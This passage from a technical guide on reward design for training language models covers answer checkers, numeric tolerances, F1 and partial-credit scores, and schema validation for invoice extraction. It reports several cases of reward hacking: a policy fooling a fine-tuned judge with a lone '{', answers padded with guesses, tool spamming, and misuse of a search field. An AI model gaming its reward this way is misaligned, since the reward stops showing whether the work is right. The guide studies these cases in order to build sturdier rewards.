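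Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question, so a better algebra program cannot settle every case. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The first is wrong if the question asks for an exact result but acceptable if an applied problem expects a rounded one. A checker that compares only the two answers cannot distinguish these cases.

Numeric comparisons need a tolerance, since computers round decimal numbers. An absolute tolerance allows the same difference for every amount, while a relative tolerance allows a fixed percentage. For money, an absolute tolerance of less than a cent is enough. Wang and colleagues allow a difference of 0.000001 in totals. A tolerance that is too wide rewards wrong answers. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a 10% tolerance caused learning to stop early.

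### Xin's audit of four configurations

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures checkers' errors without asking anyone to judge answers. It rewrites a reference answer by a rule that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/3 into 12/36, so a checker that rejects the rewrite has made a false negative error. Other rules do change the value, for instance by adding 1, and accepting the result is a false positive. Xin applied 43 rules to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them generated for the test, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of common mathematics checkers.

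| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Text, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

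Xin found that a full stop or a line break after the answer was often enough to cause such failures, which earlier reports had blamed on the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation. Half of the rewrites scored for that configuration were of this kind, so the 93.0% in the table partly reflects the design of the test. Even so, a few lines of code to clean up the ends of answers could prevent many of these errors.

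False negative rates in training will likely differ from these percentages, because a policy produces some kinds of rewrite more often than others. The ranking of the checkers can also change. For example, Math-Verify did much better than text comparison on the real answers in the blog post, where the model often wrote an equivalent formula in a different form. Configuration matters as much as the choice of checker, since the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

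The combined text, numeric and symbolic checker failed differently from the others. Its parser failed on 12.7% of the rewrites, so it returned no verdict on them, but every verdict it did return was correct. If a reward function gives 0 whenever its checker crashes, these failures become false negatives. A builder who logs crashes separately from rejections can see that the problem is in the parser rather than the comparison.

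The same checker also produced a false positive that an average error rate would hide. When an answer was off by one, the checker always rejected it if the reference was below 10,000 and always accepted it if the reference was 10,000 or more, because the relative tolerance was 0.01%, which is exactly 1 at 10,000. On an invoice for 50,000 euros, the same tolerance would accept a total that is 5 euros wrong. The tolerance does more damage if the program treats dates or identifiers as numbers. If 4 March 2026 is stored as 20260304, a tolerance of 0.01% is 2,026, so the checker would accept every other date in 2026.

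### False negatives on real model answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 8,000 answers that models had given to problems from four mathematics datasets, with 1,000 problems from each. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate. On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on the mathematics datasets. Their recall was lower:

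| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (text matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (symbolic) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (symbolic) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The text-matching checker has an average recall of 86%, the figure the paper emphasises. Symbolic comparison produces half as many false negatives. Neither approach works well on science questions, whose answers vary more in form.

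Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the answers. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of correct answers from two reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. A checker tested only on a weak model's answers may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

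High precision on a strong model's answers can also mislead, because the same checker is less precise when the policy is right less often. A checker that accepts 93% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones has a precision of 99% if the model is right 80% of the time, but 72% if a weaker policy is right 10% of the time.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in an answer or reference, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

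The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not the false negative rate. The researchers collected four answers to each of about 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted nearly all the other answers, its false negative rate was about 10%, similar to the 10.4% that Cai and colleagues measured for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

During training on 5,000 difficult problems, about 20% of all answers were false negatives, meaning correct answers that the checker marked wrong. By the end, around half of the problems had produced at least one. False negatives did the most harm early in training, when the checker marked every answer wrong in 50% of the groups, although only 35% contained no correct answer. In the other 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing, because every answer received a reward of 0.

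### Sending rejected answers to a second check

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so a reward function can keep their acceptances and use a language model to recheck only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 57.3, compared with 55.0 when Math-Verify was the only check. Training with both checks took 25.7% longer, but longer training with Math-Verify alone did not make up the 2.3-point difference.

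Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, for the same job. It also has 1.5 billion parameters but outputs its verdict without reasoning first, which keeps the training overhead to 6%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, average accuracy over four tests rose from 51.82% to 54.46%. Most of the gain came from one test of problems whose answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. Changes on the other three ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. Prime Verifier was also known to produce false negatives on the training problems, so the gain may be smaller with a typical dataset.

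The benefit depends on how the second model treats wrong answers, because a good rule-based checker rejects nearly all of them and therefore sends them on. Suppose the first checker has no false positives. Let s be the share of its false negatives that the second model corrects, and f the share of wrong answers that the second model accepts. The cascade then changes Youden's index, J, by

$$\Delta J = s \cdot \text{FNR} - f$$

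If the first checker rejects 7% of right answers and the second model recovers half of those, J improves only if the second model accepts fewer than 3.5% of wrong answers. If the first checker rejects 53% of right answers, as Math-Verify did in general science, and the second model again recovers half, the limit rises to 26.5%. A second model therefore helps most where the rules reject many right answers. In science, a cascade with a different 1.5-billion-parameter model improved the trained policy by 3.6 points over Math-Verify alone.

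Zhao and colleagues' design shows the second model fewer wrong answers. Their rules accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and a language model judges only the answers on which every rule abstains. They derived the rules from recurring errors in 5,000 labelled examples and kept a rule only if it caused no new errors on them. Averaged over four test sets, exact match gave the correct verdict in 57% of cases, Math-Verify in 66% and the language model alone in 91%. The rules and the model together reached 93%, with about a third fewer calls to the model.

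### A more accurate check that the policy hacked

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their cascade by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. Among the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%.

After about 450 training steps, the reward from the cascade rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned model accepted. The policy's best checkpoint, saved before the collapse, scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from Math-Verify alone. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, the policy trained with the fine-tuned model scored 3.2 points lower than the one trained with Math-Verify alone, and in science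 it ended slightly below its starting point.

To find out which models have such weaknesses, Huang and colleagues gave them 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted single symbols in 29.5% of cases and the original model in 23.6%, although the policy had not exploited the original model in training. The researchers suspect their policy was not strong enough to find the weakness, so one training run without exploitation does not prove that a second check is safe.

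Models that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of manipulative answer. When it served as the second check in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. It can also help if the first checker rejects any answer without a letter or digit, with no second check, so that a lone "{" never reaches the model. The risk of rewarding manipulative answers is even greater when a reward function relies on a judge alone.

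### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical reasoning steps. A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In the mathematics data that Zhu and Kang rechecked, 9.0% of the problems had correct answers missing from the reference.

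Invoice data tends to be cleaner, but errors remain. In *Table understanding in structured documents* (2019), error-finding programs flagged nearly 3% of the labels in a collection of invoices. Wang and colleagues had experts inspect samples from every batch and returned any batch in which a field's accuracy fell below 97%. The finished labels were 98.7% accurate on average. Each document has 19 fields, so if errors are independent, about 22% of the documents contain at least one wrong label.

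Hemmer and colleagues relabelled two public sets of receipts and found inconsistent amounts in 3.5% of the documents in one set and 4.5% in the other. The most common reason was the mixed use of periods and commas, which turned correctly copied text into wrong numbers. Some documents had amounts that the data format could not represent, such as a discount given only as a percentage, and others were partly unreadable. A few receipts contained arithmetic mistakes. For these, the builder must decide whether the reference should hold the printed total or the corrected one, and tell the policy which to return.

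Wrong references do the most harm when they match the policy's own mistakes, and they can also go unnoticed. This can happen when the program that created the references also parses the policy's answers. Suppose it parses a printed total of 1.190,00 as 1.19 both times. The checker then accepts a policy that copies the printed total, which looks correct, but it also accepts a policy that returns 1.19.

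### Choosing a comparison

Exact match is the right choice for short answers with one standard form, such as a date in a prescribed format, a tax number, a currency code or an option from a fixed list. It takes little compute, is predictable and gives the policy little room to exploit it. If right answers come in several forms, the builder can first ask for one of them. For example, an instruction to write dates as 2026-03-04 removes the need for code to interpret ambiguous dates such as 04.03.2026. The policy can learn the format quickly as long as some of its early answers use it.

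Format instructions cannot remove differences in wording. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a medical example in which the prompt asks for a single lower-case phrase without punctuation. Of 100 answers, 84 still failed an exact match. Some of these were wrong, but one was "gallstone ileus" where the reference had "gall stone ileus".

For such answers, the builder can store several accepted forms with each reference. This adds few false positives because the list is finite and people can check it. A second model makes sense only for fields whose valid forms no one can list in advance. Wang and colleagues, for example, use one for sellers' names and places, where "Co." and "Company" mean the same, but not for dates or totals. For the example invoice, the choices might be:

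| Field | Reference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2026-03-04 | Exact match |
| Total | 1190.00 | Numeric, within half a cent |
| Supplier, for a payment system | Full registered name | Exact match after unifying spaces and character encoding |
| Supplier, for a clerk | Registered name and known variants | Exact match with any variant, then a second check |

Line items need a method that gives partial credit, such as F1, because exact match on the whole list would give no credit for a list with one small mistake.

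Leaving out every example whose answer is hard to compare would avoid many false negatives, but the policy would get no practice on them. Xu and colleagues trained one policy on 5,000 problems with simple answers and another on 5,000 problems that often caused false negatives, using Prime Verifier for both. On the test with hard-to-check answers, the policy trained on simple answers scored 53.01%, while the other scored 58.64% despite its less reliable rewards. The two training sets differed in other ways, so the difficulty of checking may not explain the whole gap.

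## F1 and other partial-credit scores

A partial-credit score, most commonly F1, is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the answer agrees more closely with the reference. It lets the policy learn even when it rarely gets a whole answer right, but it also rewards wrong answers that resemble right ones and items that the policy has only guessed.

### Precision, recall and F1

F1 compares the units in the answer with the units in the reference. The units can be words, or items such as the line items of an invoice. Precision is the share of the answer's units that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's units that the answer contains. If the answer has a units, the reference has r units, and m units match, then

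$$P = \frac{m}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{a+r}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. When precision is 1 and recall is 0.1, F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

Suppose the policy returns three line items for the example invoice:

```json
[
  {"description": "Desk chair", "quantity": 4, "amount": 800.00},
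  {"description": "Desk lamp", "quantity": 2, "amount": 100.00},
  {"description": "VAT", "quantity": 1, "amount": 190.00}
]
```

The second amount is the price of one lamp instead of two, and the tax is not a line item. If an item counts as correct only when all three of its fields match, one of the three returned items is correct, and the reference has two. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.40. If each field is scored separately, five of the nine returned fields are correct, the reference has six, and F1 rises to 10 / 15 = 0.67. An accountant cannot use a line with a wrong amount, so scoring whole items is better here.

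The program also has to pair the items one to one. Suppose it only checks whether each returned item appears somewhere in the reference. A policy that lists the chair twice and leaves out the lamp then has two matches, and its F1 is 1. Comparing sets, which ignore repetition, prevents this, but if an invoice contains two identical lines, a policy can leave one out without losing credit. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define F1 over sets of words, so repeating a word doesn't change the score. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as property calculators. One of their rewards counts the calls as a list, so each repeated call lowers precision.

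### Similar words, different meanings

Word-level F1 can score a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "not guilty", the wrong answer "guilty" shares one word with it and scores 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, while the right answer "acquitted" shares none and scores 0. When both appear in the same group, training makes "guilty" more likely and "acquitted" less likely.

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with an LLM judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found many cases where the two disagreed. The wrong answer "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against "2 June 1943", as did "Laurel McGraw Wagner" against "Lauren McGraw Wagner". Some right answers scored 0, including "Second" for "2" and "56,000" for "56000". Their definition of F1 removes punctuation, which should have made the last pair match, so the program may have replaced the comma with a space.

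Fuzzy matching compares characters instead of words. One common version doubles the number of characters that two texts share in the same order and divides it by their combined length. This works well for spelling variants such as "gallstone ileus", which failed OpenAI's exact match against "gall stone ileus" but scores 0.97 with fuzzy matching. But similar spelling does not imply similar meaning. If the reference diagnosis is "gout", the answer "gouty arthritis", another name for the disease, scores 0.42, while "pseudogout", a different disease, scores 0.57. It is also unsuitable for amounts, since 7190.00 scores 0.86 against 1190.00.

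ROUGE is a family of scores for comparing a summary with a reference summary. Its variants count shared words, shared word pairs or, in ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE can roughly measure coverage for long texts that have no single correct wording. But it still gives credit to answers with the opposite meaning. "Guilty" scores 0.67 against "not guilty" on ROUGE-L, and in a long paragraph a missing "not" would barely change the score.

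### What partial credit adds to a group

GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a group. Suppose the policy answers the example invoice eight times and never returns exactly the right list:

| Number of answers | Items returned | Items correct | Exact match | F1 | Advantage with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
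| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.51 |

With exact match, every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from this invoice. With F1, it learns most from the answer that includes both items. But that answer also lists the tax as a third item, so training makes this mistake more likely too, at least until the policy produces a better answer for comparison.

With partial credit, GRPO can also magnify differences that do not matter, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven supplier names score 0.97 on a fuzzy comparison and an eighth scores 0.98, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. A policy that is nearly always right may then learn mainly about spelling and punctuation. The builder can prevent this by rounding the scores or treating every score above a threshold as 1.

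### Why F1 rewards guessing

A policy can often raise its expected F1 by including an uncertain item in the list, even one that is probably wrong. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure* (2014) that maximising F1 requires including every item whose probability of being right exceeds half of the best attainable F1.

The proof is short. Suppose a list contains N items, of which T are right on average, and the reference contains M items on average. Computed from these expected counts, the score is

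$$F = \frac{2T}{N+M}$$

Adding an item that has probability p of being right changes the score to

$$F' = \frac{2(T+p)}{N+M+1}$$

F′ is larger than F exactly when p(N + M) > T, which means

$$p > \frac{T}{N+M} = \frac{F}{2}$$

By the same calculation, removing an item raises the score if its probability is below F/2. The best list therefore consists of the items above that threshold.

If the best attainable F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%. For example, a list of ten items with eight correct scores 0.80 against a ten-item reference. Adding an item that is 45% likely to be right raises the expected score to 0.805, even though the item is probably wrong. Adding one that is 35% likely to be right lowers it to 0.795. The threshold is lower for difficult documents. When the best attainable F1 is 0.4, adding an item that is only 21% likely to be right raises the expected score.

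The derivation assumes that the probabilities are accurate. It also divides one expected count by another, which is a good approximation to the average F1 only when there are many items. On a short invoice, the exact threshold can differ a little from the formula's. If the policy is certain of four items and unsure of a fifth, wrongly including or wrongly omitting the fifth lowers F1 by 1/9, so the exact threshold is 50%, while the formula gives about 47%.

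Listing several guesses also raises the expected reward when a question has only one answer and the reward is word-level F1. Suppose the policy has narrowed a question down to two equally likely names with no words in common, each two words long. Choosing one earns 0.5 on average, while giving both earns 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 every time. With k such names, listing all of them earns 2/(k + 1), which is always more than the 1/k from choosing one.

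For an accountant, an invented line item may be worse than a missing one. The builder can take this into account with a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{a+\beta^2 r}$$

A β below 1 gives precision more weight than recall. The same derivation gives a threshold of F_β/(1 + β²), so with a β of 0.5 and a best attainable score of 0.8, an item must be at least 64% likely to be right to be worth including. A simpler alternative is to add 1 for each right item and subtract a fixed penalty λ for each wrong one. Including an item then raises the expected reward if its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a λ of 3, regardless of how difficult the document is. But if the penalty is too high for a weak policy, its best answer is an empty list.

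### Exact match and F1 in search agents

Most direct comparisons of exact match and F1 as training rewards come from search agents, models that query a search engine and read the results before answering. The questions usually ask for a name, a date or a place. Three studies trained the same model with different rewards: *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026), *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the average percentage of test questions answered correctly after training with each reward.

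| Study | Policy and algorithm | Exact match | F1 | F1 with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B, GRPO | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Reinforce++ | 39.7 | 60.6 | not tested |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Song and colleagues counted a test answer as correct if it contained the reference, while the other two studies required an exact match. The addition in the first row is a minimum reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. In the last two rows, it is a penalty of 0.1 for not searching and another of 0.1 for not answering.

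Jayadas and colleagues best isolated the effect of the reward. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three rewards and three random seeds, and kept everything else the same. The model trained on exact match scored lowest for every seed, even though exact match was also the test measure. If the reward made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance of exact match coming last all three times, and an 11% chance of any one of the three rewards doing so. The researchers selected each run's best checkpoint on the same test sets they report, which inflates the scores, and only the largest of the three gaps is clearly bigger than this effect. When they continued the exact-match run that had the largest gap from step 180 to step 310, its score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, so models trained on exact match may just learn more slowly.

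Groups with identical rewards could explain a slow start. Early in training, fewer than 5% of the answers matched exactly, so with five answers per question, at least 78% of the groups contained no exact match and gave the policy nothing to learn from. The researchers did not record how much the rewards varied within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, larger groups might help as much as F1 does. With 16 answers per question, at least about 46% of the groups would have had no exact match.

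On questions that require several facts, the models trained with exact match also failed to reach an answer more often, in 22.8% of attempts compared with 12.7% for those trained with F1. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models scored slightly higher, at 38.6% against 37.8%. Their lower overall score on these questions therefore came more from unfinished attempts than from worse answers.

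Song and colleagues found a much larger advantage for F1, but their comparison changed more than the type of score. The exact-match reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the F1 reward ranged from 0 to 1. Both rewards subtracted 2 for a wrong format, so correctness had twice as much weight relative to format with exact match. They trained one model with each reward. The two models performed similarly on the HotpotQA test set, with 55.0% exact matches for the exact-match reward and 58.0% for F1, but differed widely on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 29.0% and 55.4%, although the training data included questions from both sources. A single bad training run could produce this pattern.

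In experiments by Xu, Lu and colleagues, plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy increasingly stopped giving answers. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. They point out that a missing answer and a wrong one both earned 0, so the reward gave the policy no incentive to answer. This explanation is incomplete, since exact match also gives 0 in both cases and did not cause the same collapse. Adding the two penalties stopped the collapse and lifted F1 above exact match. But the researchers did not add them to the exact-match reward, so the final comparison does not show which score is better under equal conditions.

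Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Song and colleagues found F1 better with a model of the same size. The plain F1 reward in the 0.8-billion-parameter experiment did not cause a collapse, so F1 does not always need a penalty for missing answers. The training algorithm may matter, because PPO and Reinforce++ do not compare answers within a group, and the problem of all-zero groups therefore applies directly only to the GRPO experiment. No one has yet identified what makes a policy stop answering under F1.

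Wan and colleagues compared F1 with an inexpensive LLM judge as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO three times with each reward, and the models trained with the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scored clearly higher on the test. A larger model from the same family, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the test, which may have favoured the judge-trained policy. This is less of a concern because the researchers mostly agreed with the 100 test verdicts they inspected, and a reward judge from another company, GPT-5 Nano, worked about as well. Their finished agent scored 71.07%, compared with 61.40% for the first version, but it also used a different algorithm, better training data and a more forgiving test procedure.

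The judge had an easy task, since it only compared a short answer with a reference. It could match "Second" to 2, which a score based on shared words cannot do. This result doesn't show how reliable judges are on harder tasks.

### Recall without precision

Recall never falls when the policy adds material, so a reward based on recall alone encourages longer answers. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based on the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The model padded its answers with irrelevant information and performed much worse than models trained with other rewards.

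They then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$0.2 \times \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2 \frac{a}{8r},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

Here, a is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. The answers became much shorter, but the policy still gamed the reward by listing several possible answers. The formula allows this because the penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is a two-word name, the policy can list eight different two-word names without a penalty. Replacing recall with an LLM judge improved the result by 34.71 points over plain recall and by 19.48 points over recall with the penalty. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge for both the training reward and the evaluation, so these differences may be inflated.

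A reward for containing the reference has the same weakness. Song and colleagues also tried this version, which they call cover exact match, and the policy often gave long answers that added unnecessary information to the right one. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on simulated search results. They report that a policy trained with exact match wrote very long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one, so they switched to F1. But under the usual exact match, which they use for their tests, a longer answer scores 0 even if it includes the reference. They do not define the version they used as a reward. It probably checked only whether the answer contained the reference, and if so, their result is not evidence against true exact match.

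The chemistry agent that Dariani and colleagues trained shows the problem with tool calls instead of words. It can choose from 137 tools, but the questions need only 3.15 calls on average. If the reward is recall over tool names, a policy can get full marks by calling every tool it can, which the researchers call tool spamming. Suppose a question needs three tools, and the policy uses each of its 16 permitted turns to call a different tool, including those three. Its recall is 1, but its F1 is only 6 / 19 = 0.32.

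Precision alone fails in the opposite way. A policy can have a precision of 1 on every invoice by returning only its highest-confidence line item.

### When to use F1

F1 works best when the answer is a list of separate items, such as line items, the medicines in a doctor's letter or the parties to a contract, and the program can check each one reliably. One wrong word or digit can make a date, an amount or a name useless, so F1 is unsuitable for those and exact match is safer.

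The unit of scoring should be the smallest part of the answer that someone could use on its own. On an invoice, that is a whole line item with the right quantity and amount. The program can match returned items to reference items by a fuzzy comparison of their descriptions, as long as it then compares the numbers exactly.

Several guards are easy to add:

- Pair the items one to one, so that duplicates count as errors.
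- Use a β below 1 or a fixed penalty if an invented item does more harm than a missing one.
- Define the score for an empty reference list, where F1 can divide zero by zero. An empty answer should then earn 1, and an invented item should earn 0.
- Log missing answers separately from wrong ones. If they become more common, a small penalty like the one Xu, Lu and colleagues used may stop the trend.

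The builder should also measure how often the whole list is correct on invoices kept out of training, because a higher partial-credit reward does not always mean that more lists are entirely correct. For one seed in the experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, F1 with the minimum reward had the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak exact-match rate, 20.5%.

Scoring a few hundred groups of the policy's answers with exact match can help determine whether to use F1. If most groups contain both right and wrong answers, exact match gives the policy enough to learn from, and F1 would mainly add credit for near misses. If nearly all groups contain only wrong answers, the policy needs partial credit, larger groups or easier examples to start learning.

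## Schema validation and format rules

A schema validator tests whether an output has the right form, and it rarely makes mistakes. It does not compare the output with the invoice, so an output with wrong values can still pass. Most reward functions for structured output therefore add a content score, such as F1 over the fields. How they combine the two scores largely determines what the policy learns first.

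### What a validator tests

A schema is a machine-readable description of the output that a program expects. For JSON, developers usually write it in the standard JSON Schema language. A validator first parses the text, which fails if a bracket is missing or a quotation mark inside a value is not escaped. It then checks that the required keys are present, that each value has the right type, and that values such as currency codes come from the permitted list. A schema can also set patterns for text and ranges for numbers.

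Models without special training often fail these tests when the schema is complicated. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas, which nest their definitions 17 levels deep on average. GPT-4o passed only 61% of the tests based on them. An invoice schema is much simpler, and this output passes it:

```json
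{
  "supplier": "ACME",
  "date": "2020-01-01",
  "total": 1.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Item", "quantity": 1, "amount": 1.00}
  ]
}
```

Every value is wrong for the example invoice, but all the fields are present and have the right types. The date is a real calendar date, and the line item adds up to the total. A policy could return this output for every invoice without reading any of them. A stricter schema could rule out an empty list or a total of zero, but not a plausible wrong amount.

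Schemas can also be looser than their builders expect. JSON Schema permits extra fields unless the schema forbids them, and some validators don't check date formats unless the builder enables that check. A policy can also satisfy a schema by putting a value in a free-text field instead of the correct one. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, retells a case from the e-commerce company Shopify, which trained an assistant to turn requests into customer filters. When a request asked for customers whose status was "enabled", the policy learned to search the customers' tags for that word instead of using the account status field. A policy could misuse an optional "notes" field in the invoice schema in the same way.

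### When constrained decoding makes a validity reward unnecessary

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the training run samples its answers this way, every finished answer is valid. A validity reward would then add the same constant to every score in a GRPO group, which has no effect on training, so the reward function needs only a content score.

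If the finished product uses constrained decoding but training does not, the policy can still write invalid answers then. A validity reward would mostly teach it format rules that the decoder will enforce anyway. The reward function still has to handle answers it cannot parse, but it can give them 0.

Even with constrained decoding, an answer that reaches the length limit before its last bracket is invalid, so the parse test should stay. The training algorithm also has to apply the same restrictions when it computes token probabilities. Otherwise, it updates the policy using probabilities that differ from those that produced the answer. Some services also support only part of JSON Schema. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract structured data from images. Its comparison of OpenAI's and Google's structured output modes with ordinary prompting used only 1,200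 of about 1,800 examples, because both services had to support each example's schema.

All six models in that comparison extracted fewer fields correctly in the structured mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o, validity rose from 92.4% to 99.7%, but the share of correct fields fell from 63.0% to 60.5%. For GPT-5, validity also fell, from 99.7% to 95.0%. A builder should therefore measure both validity and content before relying on a structured mode.

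Estimates differ on how much constrained decoding slows generation. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) used the Outlines library with Qwen3-4B to generate recipes as JSON. All the outputs were valid, but the model produced 15 tokens per second instead of 91. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) call the delay slight. The software and the complexity of the schema probably account for much of the difference.

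### Ways to combine validity with content

Let c be a content score between 0 and 1. The usual ways to combine it with validity are:

| Form | Reward for a valid output | Reward for an invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | c | 0 |
| Multiplier | c | αc, with α below 1 |
| Bonus | c + b | c, or 0 if the program cannot score the content |
| Floor | f + (1 − f)c | 0 |
| Penalty | c | −λ |

A multiplier needs a content score for the invalid output, so it works only for outputs that parse but break the schema.

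Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained a search agent with a penalty:

$$R = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if the format is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

For another search agent, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, used a floor:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 + 0.9\,F_1 & \text{if the format is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under GRPO, these designs differ only in how much weight they give format relative to content, because GRPO ignores any constant added to all the rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them. Adding 1 to the first reward and halving it gives 0.5 + 0.5 F1 for the right format and 0 for the wrong one, which is a floor of 0.5. The floor of 0.1 in the second reward is equivalent to a penalty of 0.11. The first design's penalty is 1, so it gives format nine times as much weight relative to content. A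 bonus is also equivalent to a floor or penalty if invalid outputs earn nothing, and a gate is the case where the bonus, floor or penalty is zero.

Feng and colleagues combined a penalty with a multiplier:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the output is not valid JSON} \\ 0.8\,m^2 & \text{if it is JSON but breaks the schema} \\ m^2 & \text{if it fits the schema} \end{cases}$$

Here, m is the share of reference fields that the output matches. Squaring it favours nearly complete answers, since raising m from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. An output that breaks the schema needs about 12% more matching fields to get the same reward as one that follows it. If no field matches, following the schema doesn't increase the reward. Because m measures only recall, invented fields don't reduce the reward unless the schema forbids them.

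The Japanese company Stockmark used a gate for a model that converts page images into JSON. Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026), in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, give the reward as

$$R = V \cdot (0.15\,S_{\text{schema}} + 0.45\,S_{\text{text}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{table}} + 0.05\,S_{\text{formula}} + 0.10\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.05\,S_{\text{picture}})$$

V is 0 if the output does not parse, lacks the top-level list of page elements, stops before the end or degenerates badly. Otherwise, V is 1. Each S is a score between 0 and 1, and the first measures whether individual elements are well formed.

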